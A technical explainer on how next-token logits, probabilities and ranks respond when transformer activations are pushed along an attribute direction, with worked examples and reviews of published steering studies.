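# How next-token logits respond as activations are pushed along an attribute direction

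## What it means to push an activation and read the logits

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, a researcher adds a fixed vector to its internal activations, and the rest of the computation uses the altered values. Adding a vector that represents joy, for example, usually makes the continuation more joyful.

The same method can also be used for measurement. A researcher can add the vector at ten strengths, record the score of every possible next word at each strength, and plot the scores as curves. Some curves are straight lines. Others level off, stay flat and then jump, or rise and then fall. The shapes provide information about how the model uses the vector, but less than they first seem to, because each shape depends partly on what the researcher chooses to plot.

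### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. How a word is split can depend on its capitalization and on whether a space comes before it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which " weddings" with a leading space is one token, while "Weddings" with a capital and no space is split into three. Anyone tracking a word's score therefore has to choose which token stands for it.

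The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own, with 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which computes something new from what the position already holds. Both add their results to the stream. A layer can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. After the last of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. If a researcher adds a vector halfway through the layers, that vector becomes one more term in the sum, along with whatever the later layers compute in response to it.

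Two steps turn the finished sum into scores. The final normalization (LayerNorm in GPT-2, RMSNorm in the Llama models) rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, then takes the dot product of each row with the rescaled vector. The result for a token t is its logit:

z(t) = u(t) · N(x)

Here x is the residual stream after the last layer, N is the final normalization and u(t) is the token's row in the unembedding. Logits can be any real numbers and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

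p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), with the sum running over every token s in the vocabulary

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### A direction for an attribute

An attribute direction is a vector d in activation space that a researcher takes to represent some attribute, such as joy, refusal, or a particular answer. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models represent attributes as directions, so that moving an activation along d gives it more of the attribute.

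The commonest recipe for d is a difference of means. Run the model on texts that have the attribute, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, and average. Do the same for texts that lack it. Then subtract the second average from the first:

d = (mean activation with the attribute) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two joyful texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1). Two joyless texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 0). Its second entry is 0 because that entry, though it varied from text to text, had the same average in both groups.

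Any difference between the groups stays in the vector, whether wanted or not. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) keep the unwanted part small by using pairs of prompts that differ in a single token. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers record the activation at the letter and average the difference over many pairs. If "A" marked the behaviour in most pairs, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B". In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) guard against this by randomizing which letter goes with the behaviour.

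The comparison group matters as much as the group with the attribute. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) distinguishes a contrastive comparison group, which expresses the opposite concept, from a random one, which merely lacks the concept. "Joy minus grief" and "joy minus ordinary prose" are different vectors, and there is no reason to expect the logit of "sad" to respond to them in the same way. Turner and colleagues used just one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and report that "Love" on its own, with nothing subtracted, worked less well.

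A difference of means shows how two sets of activations differ on average, but not how that difference affects later layers. Finding that out requires an intervention.

### The push

The intervention is a single addition. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αd

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number α is the steering coefficient. At α = 0 the model is untouched, and a negative α pushes away from the attribute. A sweep is a series of such runs on the same prompt or prompts, with a different α each time.

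Two sweeps with the same d can disagree because of choices that the formula leaves open and a careless write-up omits, such as the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found the largest effects around layer 13. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers, the effect dropped steeply at about layer 17. They suggest that by that depth the model may already have used the information, so changing it no longer helps. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found that a wedding vector worked best when added at layer 6, while a more abstract conspiracy vector did better at layer 23. The layer also affects how directly the push reaches the logits, since a push at layer 6 of 48 passes through many more nonlinear steps than a push at layer 40.

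The choice of token position makes a subtler difference. The next-token logits are computed from the residual stream at the last position. Tan and colleagues add their vector at that position, so it reaches the unembedding directly as well as through its effects on later layers. Turner and colleagues add theirs starting at the first token of the prompt and exclude the modified positions when they measure token probabilities, so the push can affect the measured predictions only through attention in later layers. They also found that modifying the last stream reliably produced broken syntax.

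The size of the push depends on the length of d as well as on α, since doubling d and halving α gives the same addition. If d is a plain difference of means, α = 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two group averages. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours, which makes the behaviours comparable but means that α = 1 no longer corresponds to that distance. They did not rescale across layers, although the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed their search for the best layer.

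A more useful number is the length of αd divided by the length of h. Turner and colleagues calculated this ratio for an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL. At a coefficient of 1, the vector was about as long as the activation it was added to. They used a coefficient of 10 and roughly estimated that about 90% of the stream after normalization then came from the vector and the rest from the prompt. With a push this large, a curve may bend for reasons that have little to do with anger. In *Activation Addition*, an early version of the same paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues call coefficients with absolute values between 3 and 15 typical.

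| Study | Model | Layer | Positions pushed | Values of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | usually 6 to 24 | from the first token of the prompt | usually 3 to 20 in the search for a good setting |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | 13 in the main tests | every position after the prompt | −1, 0, 1 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat; Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 13; 21 | the last token | −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 |

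The same α need not bring two prompts to the same place, because α measures how far each activation moves from where it started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present. If one prompt already leans towards refusal and another does not, they will still differ after the same push, so a plot of the sweep needs to show the value at α = 0 as well as the slope.

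### Four ways to plot one response

Researchers have not settled on a single quantity to measure after pushing an activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recount that earlier studies plotted the probabilities of individual next tokens, the probability of a target behaviour, the probability that a concept is present, or the difference between two logits. Four measures cover most of what matters for a next-token curve. Each is computed for a target token, meaning a token that expresses the attribute.

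- The raw logit is z(target), straight from the unembedding.
- The logit difference is z(target) − z(other), for some chosen comparison token.
- The probability is p(target), after the softmax.
- The rank is the target's place when all tokens stand in order of their logits, with 1 for the highest.

The raw logit looks like the most direct of these and is the easiest to misread. Add the same constant c to every logit. Each exponential in the softmax grows by the factor exp(c), so the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor, and it cancels:

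exp(z(t) + c) / Σ exp(z(s) + c) = exp(c) exp(z(t)) / (exp(c) Σ exp(z(s))) = p(t)

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the raw logits but leaves their differences, their ranks and the token probabilities unchanged. The three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have the same probabilities at 102, 101 and 100. If the logit of "happy" rises by 3 during a sweep, "happy" may have become far more likely, or every logit may have risen by 3 and left the prediction unchanged. Such shifts can easily arise. The average of all the logits is the dot product of the normalized activation with the average row of the unembedding, so any push that moves the activation along that average row raises the logits slightly on average.

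The logit difference avoids the problem because the constant drops out in the subtraction. It also has a direct interpretation. Dividing one softmax probability by another removes the shared denominator, which leaves

z(target) − z(other) = log( p(target) / p(other) )

A difference of 0 means that the two tokens are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio by e, about 2.72. Going the other way, if Δ is the logit difference, then the target's share of the probability that the two tokens hold between them is

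1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

This is the logistic function, whose graph is an S-curve. When the two tokens are the only candidates, the share equals the target's probability. In a real vocabulary, thousands of other tokens can also have some of the probability.

Suppose there are only two candidates, a target and a rival, and the push changes their logit difference linearly. The target starts 4 logits behind and gains 1 logit on the rival for each unit of α, so the logit difference is −4 + α.

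| α | Logit difference | Target's probability | Target's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.119 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | tied |
| 6 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.982 | 1 |

The logit difference rises in a straight line as α increases. The target's probability follows an S-curve. It rises by about 0.10 from α = 0 to 2 and by about 0.38 from 2 to 4, and it has little left to gain after 6. The target's rank changes only at α = 4. By construction, the mechanism does the same thing at every α, so the jump in rank does not indicate a threshold inside the model, and the flattening of the probability past 6 does not mean the model has stopped responding to the push. The location of the jump reflects the target's initial 4-logit deficit rather than a property of the direction. On a prompt where the target started only 1 logit behind, the jump would come at α = 1.

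The table also doesn't determine the raw logits, because different raw logits can give the same differences, probabilities and ranks. The target could have risen from 6 to 14 while the rival stayed at 10. Or the target could have stayed at 6 while the rival fell from 10 to 2, in which case a plot of the target's raw logit would be flat throughout the sweep, even though its probability rose from 0.018 to 0.982. The target could also have fallen from 6 to 2 while the rival fell further, from 10 to −2.

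All the other measures can be computed from the full set of logits. The full set of probabilities is enough to recover every logit difference, by taking logs of ratios, but not the constant shared by all the logits. Ranks give only the order of the tokens, not the gaps between them. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are also hard to tell apart on an ordinary plot. With two candidate tokens, 0.9999 and 0.99999 look like the same point, even though the corresponding logit differences are 9.2 and 11.5.

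Some papers use log-probability, which behaves partly like the logit and partly like the probability. In the two-token example, its values are −4.02, −2.13, −0.69, −0.13 and −0.02. It rises almost linearly while the target is unlikely, then flattens because it cannot exceed 0.

Tan and colleagues plot the logit difference because they expect it to be closer to linear in the model's activations than the normalized probability of the answer, since it leaves out the softmax. They point out that the two measures always rise and fall together, so they rank any set of runs in the same order. The expected linearity is a good reason to prefer the logit difference for judging how a model responds to a push. A probability curve on its own is weak evidence of any nonlinearity before the softmax.

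### The first sweeps

Turner and colleagues made these experiments common with a method they named activation addition. They wanted to control the model's output, so they mostly counted topic words in the generated text or measured how well the steered model predicted text on the topic. They also measured individual tokens for a wedding vector, added at layer 16 of GPT-2-XL with a coefficient of α = 1. Averaged over many contexts, the log-probability of "bride" rose by 1.62, a factor of about five, and that of "wedding" rose by 1.03. The largest drop was 0.37, for "Image". The vector clearly acted on the expected tokens, but comparing α = 0 with α = 1 gives only two points, which fit a line, an S-curve and a threshold equally well.

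Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs and named the result contrastive activation addition. (Much of the later literature cites the conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), which has the same title.) Their tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model give the average probability of the answer that matches a behaviour, over 50 questions, at three values of α:

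| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or changes by humans) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Across the three points, the corrigibility curve steepens, the refusal curve flattens and the sycophancy curve turns back. These probabilities are averages over 50 questions, so converting them into logit differences would not give the average logit differences. For a single question the conversion would be valid, and refusal's probabilities of 0.56, 0.78 and 0.86 would correspond to logit differences of 0.24, 1.27 and 1.82, which still flatten. The sycophancy average fell between α = 0 and α = 1, so on at least one question the push towards sycophancy must have lowered the sycophantic answer's logit relative to the other answer's. The fall is only 0.03, so it doesn't support much of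 a conclusion.

### What the curves are for

Turner and colleagues regard the success of their method as evidence that models represent features as directions and use them. The claim that models use these directions is well supported, at least on the prompts they examined, because adding the vector moves the output in the expected way. But a test at a single coefficient, such as 10, doesn't show how the output changes as α increases, since a model that responded in proportion to α would pass it, and so would one that didn't respond until α reached 7 and then changed abruptly.

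Proportional response has a precise form. Write z(t, α) for the logit of token t when the activation is h + αd. Under a linear readout,

z(t, α) = z(t, 0) + α s(t)

where s(t), the token slope, is a fixed number for each token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues build this into the simplified model that they use for their proofs, in which a single matrix turns the pushed vector directly into logits. Real transformers have that matrix as well, in the unembedding. But between the push and the unembedding they also have attention, feed-forward networks and normalization, and none of these is a linear operation. A logit curve is a way of asking whether, along this one direction and over this range of α, the later layers and the unembedding together read the direction linearly all the same.

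## What a linear readout predicts, and where it has been found

Suppose that everything between the push and the logits amounts to a single linear map plus a constant. Each token t then has a readout vector w(t) and a constant b(t), and its logit on any prompt is

z(t) = w(t) · h + b(t)

Replacing h with h + αd splits the dot product into two parts:

z(t, α) = w(t) · h + b(t) + α (w(t) · d) = z(t, 0) + α s(t)

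The token slope s(t) is w(t) · d. The prompt affects only h, and h appears only in the baseline z(t, 0), so changing the prompt moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The logit difference between t and another token r is also a straight line, with slope s(t) − s(r). It stays straight even if the push also adds the same nonlinear amount to every logit.

The joy direction in the earlier example is (3, 0). If the readout vectors are (0.5, 1) for "happy" and (−0.5, 2) for "sad", with no constants, the token slopes are 1.5 and −1.5, so "happy" gains 3 logits on "sad" for each unit of α. A prompt with activation (1, 1) starts with the two tokens level, so its logit difference is 3α. A prompt with activation (0, 2) starts with "happy" 2 logits behind, so its logit difference is −2 + 3α, a line parallel to the first.

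A linear readout therefore predicts that the logit difference follows a straight line as the activation is pushed, and that the slope is the same for every prompt. A model can satisfy the first prediction without the second. For example, if the activation had two entries and the logit difference were their product, pushing along the first entry would give a straight line on every prompt, but the slope would equal the second entry and so vary from prompt to prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of samples on which steering lowers the target's logit difference. This share would be zero if all prompts had the same positive slope.

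### Three claims that share the word "linear"

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 447 papers from 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", up from 11 in 2023. They find that researchers use it inconsistently. Three different claims matter for reading a logit curve:

- Decoding: a linear function of the activation predicts whether the text has the attribute.
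- Steering: adding the attribute direction changes the output in the expected way.
- Proportionality: each unit of α changes the logit differences by the same amount.

Researchers test decoding with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The result can depend heavily on how they define the attribute. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes on a model of the board game Othello distinguished black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy.

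Even a perfect probe doesn't show that later layers use the information it finds. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it, and propose that a claim of use requires an intervention that produces the corresponding change in the model's output, as in the steering claim.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes on the activations predicted the ratings, and adding a vector for an emotion shifted them. The researchers mapped the probes' outputs onto the rating scale with non-decreasing curves of any shape. These results don't show whether doubling the added vector doubles the shift in ratings.

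A small example shows why it need not. Let the activation be a single number h, near 0 for texts without the attribute and near 4 for texts with it. The difference of means is then d = 4. Suppose that the later layers turn h into a logit difference between the target and a rival as follows:

logit difference = −3 + 3 · max(0, h − 2)

The max(0, ·) operation is the ReLU, a standard nonlinear step in neural networks, which outputs 0 until its input becomes positive. Here is a sweep that starts from a text with h = 0:

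| α | Pushed activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |

Decoding holds because a probe that thresholds h at 2 separates the two groups perfectly. Steering also holds, because a push at α = 1 reverses the sign of the logit difference and makes it exactly equal to that of a text with the attribute. Proportionality fails because the first half of the push doesn't change the logit difference.

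A proportional response also does not imply that the model decodes an attribute from the direction. If a researcher pushes the vector that enters the unembedding, the logits change linearly along every direction, including a random one that represents nothing, because each logit is just a dot product with that vector. This matters for the best-known theoretical argument that pushes act linearly.

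### The argument from the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, aim to connect the different meanings of "linear representation". They start from a model in which the probability of token t is proportional to exp(u(t) · λ), where u(t) is the token's row in the unembedding and λ is the vector that the unembedding multiplies. In this model, the readout vector w(t) is u(t).

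A concept, in their sense, is something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as male versus female. They treat only concepts with two values, and assume that the output word settles which value applies. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" then differ in the concept alone. The concept has a direction g in the unembedding if the difference between the rows in every such pair points the same way:

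u(queen) − u(king) = k g

where k is a positive number that may vary from pair to pair. The logit difference between the two words, which is also the log of the ratio between their probabilities, is then k (g · λ).

For the intervention they need a second vector, e, in the space of λ. They define it through pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that differ in what they imply about this concept and about no other that can vary independently. They prove that e · g is positive, while e · g′ = 0 for the direction g′ of any concept that can vary independently of the first. Adding c times e to λ therefore gives

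log( p(queen) / p(king) ) = k (g · λ) + c k (g · e)

The left side increases linearly with c. For a pair that differs in another concept, such as "king" and "King", the added term is zero, so the ratio does not change. The theorem states only that the target concept's probability within its pair increases and that the other concept's stays constant, while the linear increase appears in the proof.

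That line follows from the form of the model. The experiments therefore test what could have turned out false: whether word pairs share a direction, and whether some e changes one concept without changing the others. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For all but one, the word pairs aligned with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

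Pairs of contexts that differ in a single concept are hard to find, so they computed e from the unembedding rather than as a difference of means over texts. They multiplied g by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding's rows, which describes how the entries of those rows vary together across the vocabulary. They added e at strengths from 0 to 0.4 on 15 prompts that lead to "king", such as "Long live the". The male-to-female direction raised "queen" relative to "king" but hardly changed "King" relative to "king". The lower-to-upper-case direction raised the second ratio but hardly changed the first, and a French-to-Spanish direction moved neither much. Their plots draw each result as an arrow from the starting point to the point at 0.4, so they show which ratios moved but not the shape of the path between.

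They also found that "queen" was the most likely next word after "Long live the" by the time the push reached a strength of 0.2. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at 0.3 and 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second. The push favoured female words in general, as expected of a concept direction.

The unmoved ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because two randomly chosen vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and a push perpendicular to the difference between two rows cannot change the corresponding logit difference. Lee and colleagues report that later work weakened the evidence from perpendicular concept directions for this reason. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where the theory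 gives no reason to expect it. This objection does not apply to the movement of the target ratio, since a random direction would be unlikely to raise "queen" over "king" consistently across prompts.

A more serious limit, which Lee and colleagues stress, is that the proofs cover only the vector just before the unembedding and so do not support steering at earlier layers. Park and colleagues likewise say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Yet experimenters usually get their clearest results in the middle of the network. One study that Lee and colleagues cite found that both probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28, and Lee and colleagues regard the reason as an open problem. Experiments therefore have to determine whether logits change linearly when the push is made halfway through the network.

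### A sweep of 33 coefficients

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, preprint November 2025, revised March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its main tests use Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions that ask whether a given statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the rest.

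The prompt contained between 0 and 128 example exchanges before the question, with answers that fit the persona. Adding examples made the model more likely to give another answer that fit, so the researchers could vary this baseline likelihood separately from the size of the push. They added the attribute direction, a difference of means, at layer 12. They used 33 coefficients from −10 to 10, spaced 0.1 apart between −1 and 1 and more widely outside that range.

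They describe the results with a single equation:

log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The steering coefficient is m, and N is the number of examples. The α in the exponent sets how quickly further examples lose their influence, and is different from the α used elsewhere in this report. γ scales the effect of the examples, b is the starting value with no examples and no push, and a is the slope. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which equals the logit difference between the two answers as long as "Yes" and "No" hold nearly all the probability.

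For a fixed N, this is the linear readout. The examples change the baseline but not the slope. With made-up values of a = 2 and b = −4, a prompt without examples reaches even odds at m = 2. If adding examples raises the log-odds by 3, the prompt reaches even odds at m = 0.5, and the S-shaped probability curve shifts left without changing shape.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the equation as a description of belief, in which examples supply evidence for a persona and steering changes its prior probability. To derive the term a·m, they assume that concepts are nearly perpendicular directions in the activation and that a logistic classifier can read each one. Proportionality follows from these assumptions, and the data can be used to test whether they give good predictions. The equation would fit equally well if the examples and the push added to the same logit difference for some other reason.

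The equation predicted the probabilities well. For each persona, it used four fitted numbers to describe 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 coefficients and 25 numbers of examples. The researchers repeatedly withheld two or three neighbouring coefficients, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing values. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tend to express, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers that asks the model to use deliberately swapped sentiment labels.

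A correlation of 0.98 between probabilities is still a weak test of whether log-odds are linear, because large errors in log-odds hardly affect the correlation when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Much of the data lies on long flat stretches near a probability of 1, which the researchers gave less weight when fitting. Withholding three neighbouring coefficients in the centre of the sweep also leaves a gap only 0.4 wide, which almost any smooth curve could bridge. The stronger evidence is that one slope fit the data for all 25 numbers of examples.

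Each of the 725 values the equation describes is a mean over 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples and questions, and the researchers note that the equation fits such averages better than the raw data. An average can follow a smooth S-curve even when individual prompts respond with different slopes.

### Where the line ends

The log-odds rose linearly for coefficients up to about ±3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and up to about ±1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond that, the effect weakened and then disappeared. At the largest coefficients, the average probability of the persona's answer approached 0.5, even after long runs of examples that would otherwise have put it near 1. The correlations don't reflect most of this breakdown. The fits used 29 of the 33 coefficients, and the four left out are presumably ±5 and ±10, since the researchers say they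 concentrate on the range in which the response keeps moving in one direction.

An average of 0.5 could mean that the logit difference was near 0 on every question, or that the model always answered "Yes", which would match the persona on exactly half of the questions. Plotting the "Yes" and "No" questions separately would distinguish the two. In both cases, the answer no longer depends on the question's content, and the final normalization can contribute to this.

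*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) treats a similar pattern as a warning sign. In its tests of sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models, it classes a steering condition as degraded when the rate of sycophantic answers falls back to about 0.5 and the logit measure approaches what random vectors produce. The coefficients go up to 5,000 for Gemma and 500 for Qwen, whose activations are smaller at the chosen layer, so a limit of ±3 in one experiment can't be used to infer the limit in another.

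The narcissism vector had a weaker effect than the others at small coefficients, and it took a larger coefficient to break the model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the data contain a weaker signal for that persona. A simpler possibility is that the vector is shorter. The same coefficient would then push the activations less far, which would give both a gentler slope and a breakdown at a larger coefficient. Plotting the response against the distance pushed, rather than the coefficient, would test this.

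*Why Steering Works* (2026) models the whole curve by multiplying the effect of the push by a factor that stays near 1 for small coefficients and shrinks as the activation leaves the region where activations from ordinary text lie. The log-odds then rise almost linearly at first and later collapse. Because this factor lets the formula fit more shapes than a straight line can, a good fit over a wide range supports a linear readout only where the factor is close to 1.

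Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They suggest that the model may represent the personas nonlinearly, that their method for constructing the vector may have failed, or that the model may not represent these personas as distinct. In the models that did respond, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. The researchers chose the layer with the largest effect in a preliminary test with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. Their results therefore show that some layers have a nearly linear response, but not that models in general have a linear readout of personas.

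*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It states that greater steering strength does not bring a proportional gain in logit difference. The plot behind this statement shows accuracy, and it compares datasets, each at the strength the method selected for it. The plot could be flat even if every dataset had a perfectly straight logit curve, for instance if the method selected larger strengths where the slopes were smaller. Settling the question would require a sweep of steering strengths on a fixed set of prompts.

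### How long a straight line has to be

Any smooth curve looks straight if one examines a short enough piece of it. Taylor's theorem makes this precise. If D(α) is a logit difference, D′(0) its slope at the start and D″ its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, then

D(α) = D(0) + α D′(0) + ½ α² D″(ξ)

for some ξ between 0 and α. The last term is the departure from a straight line. Halving α halves the linear part but, if the bend is about the same throughout, quarters the departure, so the curve looks twice as straight.

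Suppose a logit difference follows α − α²/20. At α = 1 it is 0.95, only 5% below its tangent at α = 0. A sweep from 0 to 1 would look linear in any ordinary plot and give almost no hint that the curve peaks at α = 10 and returns to 0 at α = 20.

Several steering methods depend on the response being approximately linear for small pushes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives formulas for the effect of a push and notes that they need small pushes, because the neglected terms grow with the square of the push's length. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses Taylor's theorem to bound the error of a similar approximation. These methods can succeed even if the later layers are strongly nonlinear over longer distances.

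Taylor's theorem does not explain why prompts would share a slope, because each prompt has its own D′(0) and smoothness gives no reason for these values to agree. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares layer Jacobians, the matrices that give a layer's response to every possible small push, at activations from different runs. In Gemma-2-2B, a few directions dominated each Jacobian, and their relative strengths were much the same from sample to sample. If small pushes along a given d also have similar effects on different prompts, that is evidence of a linear readout and not just of smoothness.

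To judge the length of a straight segment, one needs a yardstick, and the natural one is how far ordinary activations spread along d. Define an activation's position along d as

q(h) = (h · d) / (d · d)

Pushing by αd raises q by α, so when d is a plain difference of means, the two groups' average positions are exactly 1 apart. In the earlier joy example, the two joyless texts both have q = 0.33, and the joyful ones have q = 1 and q = 1.67. A sweep from a joyless text with α between 0 and 0.1 would cover less than a tenth of the distance to the most joyful text, so a straight-line response over that range would be little evidence of a linear readout. At α = 3, the text would be at q = 3.33, twice the value of the most joyful text.

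By this measure, the straight segments that Bigelow and colleagues found are fairly long. Their vector is a plain difference of means, so a range of ±3 spans six times the distance between the two group averages, and ±1.5 spans three times. Straightness over such a range is hard to dismiss as merely local unless texts within each group also vary by several units along d. If the standard deviation within a group were 0.5, the ±3 sweep would reach six standard deviations to either side of a typical text. If it were 5, the sweep would stay well inside the ordinary range, and the straight line would be much weaker evidence.

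By the same yardstick, a push of m = 5 or 10 probably takes the activation to positions that no ordinary text reaches, so a bend there doesn't refute a linear readout over the range the model normally uses. Position along d is only a partial check, because a pushed activation can have an ordinary value of q and still be unusual if its other components don't match, as when the activation for a text about a funeral is pushed to a level of joy typical of a wedding. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether, beyond the straight range, their models represent a persona in some nonlinear way or represent nothing more about it.

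## How the target token's rank and probability change as tokens compete

Even when every logit changes linearly with α, the target token's probability can rise and then fall, and its rank can improve and then worsen, because other tokens' logits may rise faster. In this exactly linear readout, each logit starts at z(t, 0) and changes by its token slope s(t) for each unit of α. The persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues compared two answers, "Yes" and "No", but a push changes the logits of the whole vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

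### Each pair of tokens crosses at most once

Two straight lines with different slopes meet at a single point. Tokens t and r therefore have equal logits at exactly one value of α:

α = (z(r, 0) − z(t, 0)) / (s(t) − s(r))

As α rises past this value, the token with the higher slope overtakes the other. Two tokens with the same slope never change order. If the crossing is at a negative α, a sweep upwards from 0 doesn't show it.

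As α grows, the target overtakes tokens with lower slopes, and tokens with higher slopes overtake the target, at most once each. A new top-ranked token therefore has a higher slope than the one it replaces, and a token that loses first place can't regain it later in the sweep. Once α is past every crossing, the ranks follow the order of the slopes. If eleven tokens have higher slopes than the target and no other token has the same slope, the target ends at rank 12 on every prompt, whatever its starting rank.

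In an example with made-up numbers, three tokens compete to follow a prompt as the activation moves along a joy direction. The target token, "happy", starts with a logit of 1 and has a slope of 2. "Tired" starts at 5 with a slope of 0, and "ecstatic" starts at −2 with a slope of 2.8.

| α | Logits of "tired", "happy", "ecstatic" | Their probabilities | Rank of "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 1, −2 | 0.981, 0.018, 0.001 | 2 |
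| 1 | 5, 3, 0.8 | 0.869, 0.118, 0.013 | 2 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 3.6 | 0.445, 0.445, 0.110 | tied for 1 |
| 2.83 | 5, 6.66, 5.92 | 0.114, 0.599, 0.287 | 1 |
| 3.75 | 5, 8.5, 8.5 | 0.015, 0.493, 0.493 | tied for 1 |
| 5 | 5, 11, 12 | 0.001, 0.269, 0.731 | 2 |
| 8 | 5, 17, 20.4 | 0.000, 0.032, 0.968 | 2 |

"Happy" ranks first only between α = 2 and α = 3.75. Its probability peaks at about 0.60 near α = 2.83 and then falls almost to zero, even though its logit rises by 2 per unit of α throughout.

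Whether the logit difference rises or falls also depends on the comparison token. The logit of "happy" minus that of "tired" rises linearly with slope 2, while the logit of "happy" minus that of "ecstatic" falls linearly with slope −0.8. A researcher who plotted only the second difference might conclude that the joy direction lowers the logit of "happy".

A token's probability and rank can change direction at different values of α. In the table, the probability of "happy" starts to fall while the token is still in first place. If the logit of "tired" starts at 10 instead of 5, "happy" drops in rank while its probability is still rising. "Ecstatic" overtakes it at α = 3.75, pushing it from rank 2 to rank 3, and it returns to rank 2 at α = 4.5, when it overtakes "tired". Its probability rises throughout and peaks at 0.26 at α = 4.61. With a whole vocabulary, the target's rank can move up and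 down many times even when all the logits are linear in α, but the target can hold first place for only one unbroken stretch of α.

### Why a token's probability has at most one peak

Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p(t, α) = z(t, 0) + α s(t) − log Σ exp(z(r, 0) + α s(r))

with the sum running over every token r. To differentiate the last term, divide the derivative of the sum by the sum itself. Each exponential contributes s(r) times itself, and each exponential divided by the sum is just p(r, α). Therefore

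d log p(t, α) / dα = s(t) − m(α), where m(α) = Σ p(r, α) s(r)

The quantity m(α) is the mean slope, with each token weighted by its current probability. A token's probability rises while its slope is above this mean and falls once the mean exceeds its slope.

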